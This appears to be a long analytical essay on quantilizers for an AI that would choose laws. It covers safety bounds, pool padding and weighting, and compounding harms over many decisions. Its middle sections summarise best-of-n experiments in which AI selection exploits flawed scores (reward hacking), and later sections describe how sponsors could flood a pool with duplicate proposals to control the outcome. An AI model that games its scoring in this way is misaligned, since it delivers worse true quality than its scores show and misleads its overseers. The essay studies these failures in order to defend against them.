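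In this pool, a limit on overall divergence can fail to keep the disaster unlikely. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the over-representation factor across the AI's draws. A 1% quantilizer on 10,000 equally weighted proposals has a divergence of 4.6 from the base distribution. Another rule could have the same divergence but enact the disaster 57% of the time and spread the remaining 43% evenly over the other proposals. Limiting the average therefore doesn't limit the factor for the disaster, which is 5,700 under this rule and at most 100 under the quantilizer.

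### Why padding the pool does not help

The bound depends on the average cost of the proposals, so adding harmless ones would seem to improve it. Suppose the designers add 90,000 trivial proposals, such as bills to rename post offices, which have no hidden cost and get low scores. The harmful share falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, the base cost falls from 1.03 to about 0.1, and the bound for a 1% quantilizer falls from 103 to about 10.

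But the top 1% of the larger pool is 1,000 proposals, and the added trivial bills rank too low to be among them. A 10% quantilizer would have drawn from the same 1,000 proposals in the original pool, where its bound was also about 10. The extra safety comes entirely from optimizing less, and the designers could have had it by choosing a larger q at the start. If they want to draw from the original top 100, they need q = 0.1%, which returns the bound to 103 and the worst-case chance of a harmful draw to 20%.

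The same holds for any amount of padding. If the original proposals make up a fraction s of the larger pool, the base cost is multiplied by s, but q must also be multiplied by s to reach the same top proposals, so the bound doesn't change.

Adding harmless proposals helps only if they score well enough to displace harmful ones from the top. These are simply good proposals, and any pool would benefit from more of them. (Flooding the pool with high-scoring harmful proposals does change the outcome, which is a danger for equal weighting in particular.)

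Designers can also pad the pool by accident. About one in seven of the measures introduced in the 118th Congress was a resolution that could never become law. If the designers left these in the pool and they all ranked low, a 1% quantilizer would behave like a 1.2% quantilizer on the remaining measures. This effect is small, but pools can contain far more irrelevant material. In a brief online comment, Carey observes that language models like GPT-3 can count as quantilizers over human text, with q equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt. That probability is tiny, so the guarantee is very weak. Most human text is harmless, but most of it is also unrelated to the prompt.

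Comparing two pools by their harmful shares or base costs can therefore mislead. A fairer method is to choose q for each pool so that the AI reaches equally good proposals, and then divide each pool's base cost by its q.

### When a different weighting helps

The designers can also leave the pool as it is and change the weights. A proposal's *relative weight* is its probability divided by the probability it would have under equal weighting. In a pool of 10,000, a proposal with a probability of 0.02% has a relative weight of 2. The average relative weight is always 1.

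The expected cost under any weighting is the average, across proposals, of relative weight times cost. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and is positive when they tend to be high together. Since the average relative weight is 1, it follows that

expected cost under a weighting = expected cost under equal weighting + covariance of relative weight and cost.

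Here are two weightings of the same four proposals.

| Proposal | Hidden cost | First weighting | Relative weight | Second weighting | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40% | 1.6 | 20% | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 30% | 1.2 | 20% | 0.8 |
| C | 2 | 20% | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 |
| D | 10 | 10% | 0.4 | 40% | 1.6 |

Under equal weighting, the expected cost is 3. The first weighting has a covariance of −1.6, which lowers the cost to 1.4. The second has a covariance of +1.4, which raises it to 4.4. A weighting lowers the base cost only if costly proposals tend to get less weight. Weighting proposals democratically, or concentrating the weight on a few well-known bills, does not lower the cost unless the favored proposals tend to have lower hidden costs.

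Rare disasters account for most of the cost, so they also account for most of the covariance. In the earlier pool with one disaster, a weighting might exclude all 19 of the lesser harmful proposals but triple the weight of the disaster, which would raise the base cost from 1.03 to about 3. Evidence that a weighting disfavours most harmful proposals is therefore not enough to show that it lowers the base cost if its effect on the worst ones is unknown.

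The AI's own selection can also multiply a large relative weight. Suppose a popular proposal has a 0.5% chance in a weighted lottery over 10,000 proposals, which is 50 times its equal share. A 1% quantilizer can raise that chance to 50%, which is 5,000 times its chance in an equal lottery. The 1/q limit still holds because it compares the quantilizer with the weighted lottery, not the equal one.

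A weighting also changes which proposals fit into the top q. If it gives all the high-scoring proposals a tenth of their equal share, the designers must make q ten times smaller to reach the same ones, just as with padding. Suppose they adjust q so that every weighting draws from the same top 100. The identity then applies within that group, with relative weight measured against an equal share of the group. The quantilizer's expected cost is the average cost of those 100 proposals plus the covariance of their relative weights and costs. Reducing the weight of a harmful proposal in 8,000th place lowers the base cost, and so the bound, but it does not make the AI safer, because the AI would never have drawn that proposal. To protect people, a weighting must disfavour the harmful proposals that the AI scores highly. Removing a proposal after screening is the extreme case, with a weight of zero.

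### What happens over many decisions

A government makes many laws, and each draw raises the chance that at least one is harmful. If a single draw is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful draw in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the table, each draw is assumed to come from a fresh pool with the same mix of proposals.

| Chance that one draw is harmful | 10 laws | 100 laws | 500 laws |
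|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (random draw) | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% (10% quantilizer, worst case) | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 20% (1% quantilizer, worst case) | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 118th Congress enacted 274 laws. If a quantilizer made that many draws, keeping the chance of one or more harmful laws below 10% would require each draw to have at most a 0.038% chance of being harmful. A 1% quantilizer could guarantee this only if no more than about one proposal in 260,000 were harmful. Congress would take about 27 years at its recent rate to produce that many proposals.

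This standard is too strict for moderate harms that add up, because the original bound still covers their total, and legislatures pass bad laws and later repeal them. The standard makes sense for harms that nobody could undo, because even one would be too many.

Harms that arise from combinations of laws, like the pair of insurance bills, can grow much faster. Taylor illustrates this with two identical games. In each, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution makes every number equally likely, and q is one eighth. Suppose the hidden cost arises only when the numbers named in both games are above 0.875. Random play does this once in 64 times. Two separate quantilizers, each drawing from the top eighth of its own game, do it every time, so the expected cost is 64 times that of random play.

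The alternative is to quantilize the two games together, ranking pairs of numbers by their sum. The top eighth contains all pairs that total at least 1.5, and only an eighth of those pairs have both numbers above 0.875. The expected cost is then eight times that of random play, which is exactly the factor of 1/q that the bound allows.

The gap between the bound for separate choices and the bound for a single package widens with every further decision. Suppose one law lengthens a government's term, another removes the courts' power to review elections, and a third allows the government to postpone elections. Each law is tolerable alone, but together they let the government stay in power indefinitely. A 10% quantilizer that chooses each law separately can make this combination up to 1,000 times as likely as a lottery would, compared with at most 10 times if it chooses all three as a package.

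Taylor gives a more extreme example in which an AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell a share, and the base distribution makes each choice equally likely. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros, and after a million of them it runs the sequence as a program. Each decision is at most twice as likely as it would be under the base distribution, yet together they could encode a dangerous AI. Taylor doesn't expect independent quantilizers to do this, but limiting each decision separately cannot rule it out.

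Choosing laws in packages restores the bound but reduces the improvement over random choice. In Taylor's two games, the average total score is 1 for random play, 1.67 for the joint quantilizer and 1.88 for the two separate ones, so the joint quantilizer keeps about three quarters of the separate ones' improvement. With a hundred such games, the joint quantilizer would raise the average number from 0.5 to only about 0.55, while separate quantilizers would raise it to 0.94. This is because a random set of a hundred numbers almost always averages close to 0.5, and even the best eighth of such sets have averages only slightly higher. A government that chose a whole term's legislation as one package would be safer, but it would gain little from having an AI choose.

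The bound for a package of laws also depends on the package's own base cost, the expected harm of a random combination of laws, and there is even less evidence about that than about the harm of single proposals. As a compromise, designers could choose laws on closely related subjects together, such as all of a year's changes to health insurance, and choose unrelated laws separately. This would help only if they could tell in advance which laws might interact. Taylor suspected that separate quantilization is usually harmless, but left open what assumption about costs would permit it and still rule out the dangerous combinations.

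## What experiments on selecting from AI-generated samples show

Nobody appears to have tested whether harmful policy proposals are concentrated at the top of an AI's ranking, but researchers have tested the same question on AI systems that generate many answers or actions and pick the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n, has the same kind of safety bound as a quantilizer, so its successes and failures are the closest evidence available.

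### Best-of-n and its bound

In best-of-n, a developer draws n samples from an AI model, scores each with a second model or a program, and returns the one with the highest score. The first model supplies the base distribution. The method can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produces it. For an output with base probability b, the chance of that is at most n × b, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*). So no output becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model, and the expected cost is at most n times the base cost. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this limit in its theoretical analysis of the method.

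Best-of-100 and a 1% quantilizer thus have the same bound but choose differently. The quantilizer makes every option in its top 1% 100 times more likely and never picks anything below. Best-of-100 approaches that factor only for the very highest scores, and at the 1% mark the factor is about 37. In about 37% of cases, none of its 100 samples is in the top 1%, so it picks a lower option.

In the earlier pool of 10,000 equally weighted proposals, 20 are harmful. If these rank 1st to 20th, best-of-100 picks a harmful proposal 18% of the time and the quantilizer does so 20% of the time. If they rank 81st to 100th, best-of-100 picks one 8% of the time and the quantilizer still does so 20% of the time. Best-of-100 picks harmful proposals less often in both cases, but its average score is lower, as Taylor's optimality result implies.

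Unlike a quantilizer, best-of-n also turns into a maximizer as n grows. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N samples and returning a random one from the best N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, the AI picks at random among the top ten. As N grows, this rule becomes a quantilizer with q = 1/M. However many samples the developer draws, no output becomes more than M times as likely as in a single draw from the model. A developer can therefore approximate a quantilizer with any model that can produce samples.

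They also prove that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal, but only when measured by win rate, which is how often the chosen output is truly better than an ordinary one. Win rate counts a catastrophic answer as one loss, the same as a slightly disappointing one. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues measured expected true reward instead and found best-of-n suboptimal. Expected reward is the better guide for legislation, where a single law can account for most of the harm.

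### Early tests of quantilization

Carey tested quantilization itself in the three games described earlier. The recordings of human play covered 901 attempts at driving a car out of a valley, 3,835 runs of the one-legged robot and 380 games of video pinball. The car's score rewarded being far to the right, although the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. A maximizer parked on the right-hand hill. In pinball, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring indefinitely.

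For values of q from 50% down to 1%, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the top-scoring fraction q of the recordings. In pinball, a smaller q didn't consistently raise the score, possibly because 1% of 380 games is only about four, which is very little to learn from. A network trained this way only approximates a quantilizer, so its mixed results against plain imitation are better evidence about the practical difficulties than about the bound.

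### When more selection makes the results worse

Experiments with language models are much larger. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dubois and colleagues added errors to 25% of the preference labels, about the rate at which human raters disagree. With those labels, best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for this pattern, in which the score of the chosen output keeps rising while its true quality falls.

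In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the point where true quality peaks the "hacking threshold". They prove that, as the number of samples n grows, the expected true quality under best-of-n rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once.

One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a score that was perfectly accurate except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, best-of-n did noticeably worse than a softer form of selection, even when only the top 5% of responses were affected. Someone checking this score on random responses would have found it right 95% of the time. A more realistic experiment used small scoring models trained on the preferences of an established one, which stood in for the truth. In some runs, quality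 rose and then fell as selection became stronger. In others, the score conflicted with the established model's preferences from the start, and it was best not to select at all.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why quality can rise and then fall. Correct answers usually have higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers are often more spread out. The average matters most when there are few samples, and the spread matters most when there are many. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, wrong answers catch up at roughly

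n = exp((difference in average)² / (2 × (difference in spread)²)),

where the spread is the standard deviation. If correct answers average one point more and wrong answers have a spread half a point larger, n is about 7. If the spread is only a quarter of a point larger, n is about 3,000. They scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, and found the higher average and wider spread in most settings.

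Fringe proposals might well resemble the wrong answers. An AI would have seen few similar laws, so its scores for them could be far too low or far too high, and only the overestimates matter at the top of the ranking. But the formula doesn't account for how common bad options are. If one proposal in 500 is harmful, best-of-7 still has at most a 1.4% chance of picking a harmful one.

One remedy is to lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a second network learns to predict the scoring model's internal features on typical responses. It predicts badly when a response is unusual, and the method subtracts its prediction error from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512 samples. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MATH-500 of harder ones, and BigBench-Hard of varied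 reasoning tasks.

| Test | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, falling to 71.5 | 82.6, falling to 81.1 | 81.3, falling to 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, falling to 8.5 | 12.3, falling to 10.1 | 13.6, falling to 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, falling to 1.7 | 18.5, falling to 11.0 | 22.9, falling to 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the score and choosing the most familiar response worked best. Yu and colleagues argue that methods which keep the AI close to its base distribution are too cautious, because they treat all unusual outputs alike. This criticism applies to quantilizers, which cap every option equally whether or not its score is reliable. But the penalty gives no comparable guarantee if it measures unusualness inaccurately, and it would do nothing about harmful proposals of a familiar kind. Designers could combine the penalty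 with a quantilizer, because the quantilizer's bound holds for any score, including a penalized one.

### How rare an exploit has to be

Best-of-n can only pick from the outputs it samples, so an exploit's base probability limits how soon it can be selected. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an exact example with five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Score | True quality |
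|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Weak | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Good | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Useless | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A random draw has an expected quality of 0.31. Wahi finds that best-of-n raises this to a peak of about 0.68, but as n grows further, it selects the exploit more often and expected quality falls towards 0.10. The next table applies his formula and the quantilizer's rule, with q = 1/n, to the same outputs.

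| n | Best-of-n: chance of exploit | Best-of-n: expected quality | Quantilizer: chance of exploit | Quantilizer: expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.31 | 0.5% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.65 | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.68 | 4% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.29 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 |

The best quantilizer here, with q = 20%, beats best-of-n at any n, because it never picks the useless or mediocre outputs. Drawing from the top 1% is worse than drawing at random, even though the exploit appears in only 1 in 200 random draws. Quality starts to fall well before the exploit is common, because the weak output, like the exploit, outscores the good one.

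Wahi also tries a score that ranks the useless output highest. Best-of-2 raises that output's chance of being chosen from 50% to 75%, which lowers the expected quality from 0.31 to 0.18. The over-representation factor is only 1.5, but no amount of selection is safe. A weighted pool would have the same problem if a harmful proposal had both a large share of the weight and a high score.

### Robots that choose among actions

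Safety violations are a closer parallel to harmful laws than wrong answers to mathematics problems, which harm nobody. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, studied a simulated robot arm on 60 tasks, such as handing over a soda can or moving objects without touching a person's hand. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers then added errors to the simulator by blurring the positions of objects or making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly in its predictions.

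Without selection, the robot broke a safety rule in 10.3% of runs. Choosing the best of 75 samples with an accurate simulator cut this to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, the rate was 9.1% on average, so most of the safety benefit disappeared. The share of runs that finished the task safely rose from 43.8% to 49.8% with the accurate simulator and to 47.0% with the faulty ones. In both cases, harmful outcomes were less common than under the base model, and far below the worst case the bound allows.

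On some tasks, unlike in the average, violations rose with the number of candidates. On a group of difficult tasks near human hands, they rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from four runs in ten with 5 candidates to eight in ten with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, and there were few runs, although the rise near human hands reappeared when they added more.

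Their analysis of individual decisions is more worrying for a lawmaking AI. Their rule rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe, so the only unsafe actions left were ones it had wrongly predicted to be safe. With blurred object positions, the number of decisions that led to such an action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. More candidates gave the robot more actions that looked safe and scored well but were dangerous. Screening proposals with the same AI that scores them would have the same weakness.

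### What softer selection gives up

*Soft best-of-n* also draws n samples, but then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, all the samples are equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Its bound is tighter when λ is small. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no sample can be more than exp(λ) times as likely to be picked as another, so no output becomes more than exp(λ) times as likely as under the base model. With λ = 2, that limit is about 7.4, however many samples the AI draws.

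When only the top 5% of scores were misleading in the experiment by Khalaf and colleagues, true quality was about 10% higher with the best λ than with best-of-n for sample sizes of about 50 or more. Khattar and colleagues tried four degrees of softness with 75 candidates. The table shows the results they highlight for each kind of error.

| Simulator error | Safe completion: best-of-75 | Safe completion: soft | Violations: best-of-75 | Violations: soft |
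|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Blurred object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Moderate softness improved both measures. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of selecting, and no single setting was best in every case. The settings that worked for the two arm errors were also only slightly soft. An action that scored one typical deviation higher than another was still thousands or millions of times as likely to be chosen, so randomness mattered mainly when scores were nearly tied. A 10% quantilizer is much softer, because it is as likely to choose an option at the 5% mark as the best one.

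How much quality softer selection loses depends on whether the top scores are trustworthy. If the scores are perfect, any softening lowers quality without any benefit. Finding the right amount requires some knowledge of true quality, and the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues needs a set of outputs whose true quality is known. They suggest using a more powerful but expensive judge to rate these outputs. A government could use expert ratings, but if the experts overlook the same harm as the AI, the tuning will make the selection too aggressive.

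### How far the results apply to laws

The bounds apply to any pool, but the measured rates are specific to the pools tested. In most of these experiments, one model produced all the samples for narrow tasks, and the researchers could check an answer or rerun an action in an accurate simulator. Policy proposals come from many people with competing aims, who may disagree about whether a result counts as harm, and few proposals can be tested before they become law.

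Lobbyists and legislators would also adapt their proposals to the program that scores them, which a language model doesn't do unless somebody trains it to. If a certain kind of clause earned high scores, they would put it into more bills, and an exploit that began as one proposal in 200 could become one in ten. The bound would still hold for the new pool, but the base cost would be higher, and any earlier measurement of it would be out of date. But a pool with many authors makes it possible to favour proposals that independent sources agree on, and samples from a single model can't provide that independent agreement.

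The experiments also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Every wrong answer on a mathematics test counts the same, and a robot's run counts as one violation whether the robot brushes a hand or crushes it. These results help estimate how often selection picks a bad option, but not how much harm that option does.

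## Weighting every proposal equally

In those experiments, the developer controlled the model that produced the samples, but anyone with the right to file a policy proposal can add to the pool. Under equal weighting, the base distribution is uniform over the pool, so the harmful share and the base cost depend entirely on what people file.

### What real pools contain

Ceremonial measures are the easiest proposals in a legislature's pool to count. Straus and Nagel (2020), in *Commemorative Legislation in Congress*, found more than 18,000 proposals between 1973 and 2018 to name federal buildings, issue stamps or coins, award medals, build memorials or mark special days. That is about 800 per Congress, compared with the 19,306 measures of all kinds that members introduced in the 118th.

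Ceremonial measures make up a much larger share of the laws that pass than of the bills introduced. The 115th Congress (2017 to 2019) enacted 442 laws, and the Pew Research Center classed nearly a third of them as ceremonial, including 109 that renamed post offices, courthouses and the like. It classed the other 69% as substantive, using criteria it called deliberately generous, so that share presumably includes many technical changes. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods, but it suggests that contested policy makes up a far higher proportion of introduced bills than of enacted laws.

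Petitions are a more chaotic pool of proposals. Any British citizen or UK resident with five supporters can submit one to the UK Parliament's website. *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019* analyses 116,846 published petitions, of which officials rejected 65,762 (56.3%).

| Reason for rejection | Petitions | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Same request as an open petition | about 34,400 | 52.3% |
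| Not a matter for the government or Parliament | 16,679 | 25.4% |
| No clear action requested | 11,636 | 17.7% |
| About honours or appointments | 2,549 | 3.9% |
| Other | 476 | 0.7% |

Parliament's guidance, *What if a constituent's e-petition has been rejected?*, now puts the share of petitions rejected at around three quarters. The unofficial tracker repetition.me listed 107,915 rejected petitions and 66,389 accepted ones in January 2025. If the tracker covers the same petitions as the earlier study, the rejection rate since mid-2019 has been about 73%, which is consistent with the official figure.

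Few of these rejections have to do with harm. For example, officials rejected a petition asking for pubs to provide free soft drinks because they said that was up to the publicans. The most harmful petitions may be missing from the data, because officials leave some unpublished for defamatory, offensive or extreme content and release no details about them. These figures therefore don't show what share of petitions are harmful.

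California's pool consists of proposed laws drafted by residents. A proponent submits a text to the state's Attorney General, who prepares a title and summary. The proponent then collects signatures to put the measure to the voters. According to the California Secretary of State's *Initiative Totals by Summary Year*, 2,148 initiatives received titles between 1912 and the end of 2024. Of these, 406 gathered enough signatures, and 141, or about one in fifteen of those titled, became law.

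A pool this small also makes a 1% quantilizer behave like a maximizer. In 2023, only 31 initiatives received titles. The top 1% of 31 equally weighted proposals is less than a third of one proposal, so the quantilizer would always choose the top-scoring initiative. Even if the designers pooled every initiative since 1912, the top 1% would contain only about 21.

### The "Sodomite Suppression Act"

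In 2015, lawyer Matthew McLaughlin paid California's $200 filing fee and submitted a measure he called the "Sodomite Suppression Act". It would have required the state to kill anyone who had sexual contact with a person of the same gender, "by bullets to the head or by any other convenient method". It would also have banned gay people from public office, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge blocks lawyer's proposed 'Sodomite Suppression Act'*.

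Attorney General Kamala Harris called the measure "utterly reprehensible". KQED's *Judge Grants Harris a Delay in Processing Anti-Gay Ballot Initiative* explains that the law nevertheless required her to clear it for signature gathering unless a court intervened. She asked a court for permission to refuse, and a judge extended her deadline to 25 June. On 22 June, another judge ruled that the measure was unconstitutional on its face and that she did not have to process it.

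The ruling was narrow. McLaughlin had not defended his measure in court, and the law professor Vik Amar told CapRadio that the decision didn't allow the Attorney General to reject proposals on her own and wouldn't necessarily set a precedent.

State Assembly members Evan Low and Richard Bloom responded with a bill to raise the filing fee. One version would have set it at $8,000, according to Vote Smart's *Increases Ballot Initiative Fee*. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2015) records a later cut from $2,500 to $2,000. The governor signed the bill with the fee at $2,000, as Low's office announced in *AB 1100 will adjust fee to prepare title and summary* (2015), and the new fee took effect on 1 January 2016. Proponents get the fee back if their measure reaches the ballot.

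Even without the ruling, McLaughlin would have needed about 365,000 signatures and then a majority of the vote. A quantilizer that took its pool from official filings and weighted them equally would have skipped both stages, giving his measure the same base probability as any other from the day he paid to file it.

An AI that gave any weight to deaths would score this measure near the bottom, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to draw it. Proposals are more dangerous when the score leaves out the harm they do. CalWatchdog's *Initiative filing fee hike inspires wave of unconventional proposals* (2015) describes a measure filed later that year to put a 1,000% sales tax on political advertisements and spend the revenue on public education. An AI that scored proposals by school funding and gave no weight to free speech might rank it first.

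The same article mentions a proposal, apparently a parody of McLaughlin's measure, to make selling or eating shellfish a felony, with a fine of $666,000 and a prison sentence of up to six years, six months and six days. Equal weighting gives a parody the same chance of being chosen as a serious proposal, and an AI that enacts proposals as written would enact the parody if it were chosen.

### Whoever files most controls the weights

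Weighting every proposal equally gives more weight to people who file more proposals. Summer Lee, the representative who said she didn't introduce bills just for the sake of it, had 17 measures in the pool. A colleague with 170 would get ten times as much weight. Legislators would also have more reason to file bills, because each extra one would have a real chance of enactment, whereas most bills today fail.

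Suppose a pool of 10,000 proposals contains one harmful proposal, which the AI ranks near the top. A random draw picks it 0.01% of the time. A 1% quantilizer chooses among the top 100, so it picks the harmful proposal 1% of the time. Now suppose the harmful proposal's sponsor files copies that rank just as high. The table shows the chance of a harmful draw and the sponsor's total fees at California's old and new rates.

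| Harmful copies in the pool | 1% quantilizer | 10% quantilizer | Cost at $200 each | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | $200 | $2,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 50 | 50% | 5% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 101 | 100% | 10% | $20,200 | $202,000 |
| 1,111 | 100% | 100% | $222,200 | $2,222,000 |

With 101 copies, the pool has 10,100 entries, and the copies fill the top 1% completely. The quantilizer's bound still holds, but it now allows a 100% chance of harm, because the harmful share and q are both 1%. The sponsor has in effect chosen the law. The harder the AI optimizes, the fewer copies the sponsor needs. Controlling a 10% quantilizer takes eleven times as many copies as controlling a 1% quantilizer.

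Many copies of the same proposal can enter the pool without anyone coordinating them. On 25 June 2016, two days after the Brexit referendum, the UK petitions site published 2,540 petitions, and officials rejected 2,330 of them, mostly as duplicates. From 2011 to 2019, rejection notices referred about 1,280 times to one petition asking the government to deny a second referendum. If officials had left all those duplicates in the pool, that request would have made up slightly more than 1% of the 116,846 entries. If the AI had also scored it highest, a 1% quantilizer could only have selected that request.

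Signatures, by contrast, do not increase a proposal's weight under equal weighting. A petition for rules that would trigger a second referendum gathered 4,150,262 signatures, according to Castel's *Parliamentary e-petitions*, but it would still count as one entry.

In legislatures, many duplicates come from interest groups that write model bills for sympathetic members to introduce. In *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from such models over eight years. Most were in state legislatures, so any one legislature might receive only a copy or two of a given model. But if the designers combined the bills of all fifty states into one pool, a single organization's idea could have dozens of entries.

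These copies were detectable because they shared so much text. An AI model can now rewrite a bill a hundred times for almost no money, changing the wording, reordering the sections and slightly adjusting the sums of money. The work of drafting used to limit how many plausible bills a small group could produce. Now only the filing rules limit how many it can submit.

### What equal weighting protects

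The best reason to weight proposals equally is that good ideas often start with few supporters. Castel notes that petitions helped both the campaign against slavery and the Chartists, a working-class movement for the right to vote. When Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, few politicians were willing to act, and Parliament took another 24 years to abolish the trade. In 1839, the House of Commons voted by 235 to 46 not to consider the Chartists' first national petition, but five of the six demands in their charter later became law, including the secret ballot and pay for members of Parliament.

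A 1% quantilizer choosing from 10,000 equally weighted proposals has a 1% chance of enacting an idea like these if the idea ranks in the top 100. If another weighting gave the idea a hundredth of its equal share because so few people supported it, that chance would be at most 0.01%.

However, people remember the fringe ideas that turned out well. Nobody has counted the ones that would have done harm, so these examples show that valuable fringe proposals exist but not how common they are. Equal weighting protects good and bad fringe proposals alike, so only the AI's score distinguishes them. This is worrying because the quantilizer was meant to guard against errors in that score. For example, an AI trained on the opinions of 1839 might well have ranked the Chartists' demands near the bottom.

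Equal weighting also prevents a majority from making a proposal more likely to be chosen just by supporting it. If 60% of a country wanted to confiscate a minority's property, a proposal to do so would have the same weight as one from the minority to protect it. This protection fails if the majority files more proposals, which a larger group can easily do unless the rules prevent it.

### Merging duplicates

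The UK Parliament rejects any petition that calls for the same action as one already open. For example, officials rejected a petition to make drivers stop after running over a cat because another petition already called for much the same thing. If a quantilizer's designers rejected duplicates perfectly, a sponsor who submitted 101 copies of a proposal would have no more weight than a sponsor who submitted one.

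The designers would still have to decide which version stays. Keeping the first would let whoever files fastest set the wording. Keeping the version with the highest score would be worse. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 distinct ideas, each with a base probability of 0.01%, and one idea has 100 versions. One of those versions scores highest because it has a loophole that the AI mistakes for an advantage. If the versions share the idea's probability equally, the flawed one has a base probability of 0.0001%. If the AI keeps only the top-scoring version, the flawed one gets the full 0.01%, which makes it 100 times more likely before the quantilizer selects anything.

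Dividing each idea's probability among its versions is safer than weighting every proposal equally. A 1% quantilizer then draws each idea at most 1% of the time, however many versions people submit, and the usual bound applies without a new proof.

Deciding what counts as the same idea is harder, because sincere sponsors also file near-copies. Consumer Watchdog's *Lawmakers Should Withdraw Excessive Initiative Filing Fee Hike* (2015) says that serious groups typically submit several versions of a measure and go ahead with the most promising. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Initiative Analyses* include two versions of a 2025 measure on local taxes, both of which would require a two-thirds vote for special taxes. A reasonable person could count these as one idea or two.

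Software that compares wording would miss many rewritten versions of the same bill. Comparing what the bills would do is more reliable, but somebody has to predict their effects. If the AI predicts them, it may overlook a shared danger for the same reason that its score fails to reflect it. It might treat the earlier example's hundred proposals to move government debt into separate companies as unrelated ideas.

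Merging harmless duplicates also shrinks the pool, so the designers would need a larger q to keep the AI from optimizing harder than before.

### One proposal per person

The designers could instead limit each person to one proposal in the pool. A sponsor would then need 100 other people to file the other 100 copies. Nobody would have to judge whether two proposals are the same, and Lee would have the same weight as her more prolific colleagues.

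Weighting every proposal equally doesn't stop people from coordinating. If the AI ranks a group's proposal highest, the group can fill the top fraction q of the ranking once its members make up that fraction of everyone who files. With a 1% quantilizer and ten million participants, the group would need 100,000 members, which is a serious obstacle, but with only 10,000 participants it would need 100, which many organizations could manage.

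Congress has 535 voting members, so one proposal from each would make an even smaller pool. A 1% quantilizer would in effect choose among the top 5.35 proposals and would enact a top-ranked harmful one about 19% of the time, so a single member could make law without persuading anybody. Raising q to 10% would lower the chance to about 1.9%, so with a pool this small, the rule is safe only if the AI optimizes weakly.

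The rule also requires reliable proof of identity. UK petitioners need five supporters, which makes it slightly harder to flood the system with petitions, but a group can still take turns supporting one another's petitions. People with several good ideas would have to drop all but one or find someone else to file the rest. But members limited to one bill might choose it more carefully, especially if it had a real chance of taking effect.

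### Entry fees

California's experience gives some idea of what a fee does. The table uses the Secretary of State's figures for the nine years before and after 2015, the year before the fee increase took effect.

| | 2006 to 2014 | 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiatives given a title | 463 | 205 |
| Average per year | 51 | 23 |
| Gathered enough signatures | 49 | 34 |
| Share that gathered enough signatures | 11% | 17% |

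The number of initiatives fell by 56%, while the number with enough signatures fell by only 31%, as one would expect if the fee mainly discouraged people with little chance of success. But the number of titles had already fallen from 73 in 2009 to 34 in 2014. The announcement also seems to have set off a rush to file at the old price. The state had received 58 proposals for the 2016 ballot by August 2015 and 118 by mid-December, and CalWatchdog attributes much of the increase to the coming deadline. Some of those sponsors might otherwise have filed in 2016 or later.

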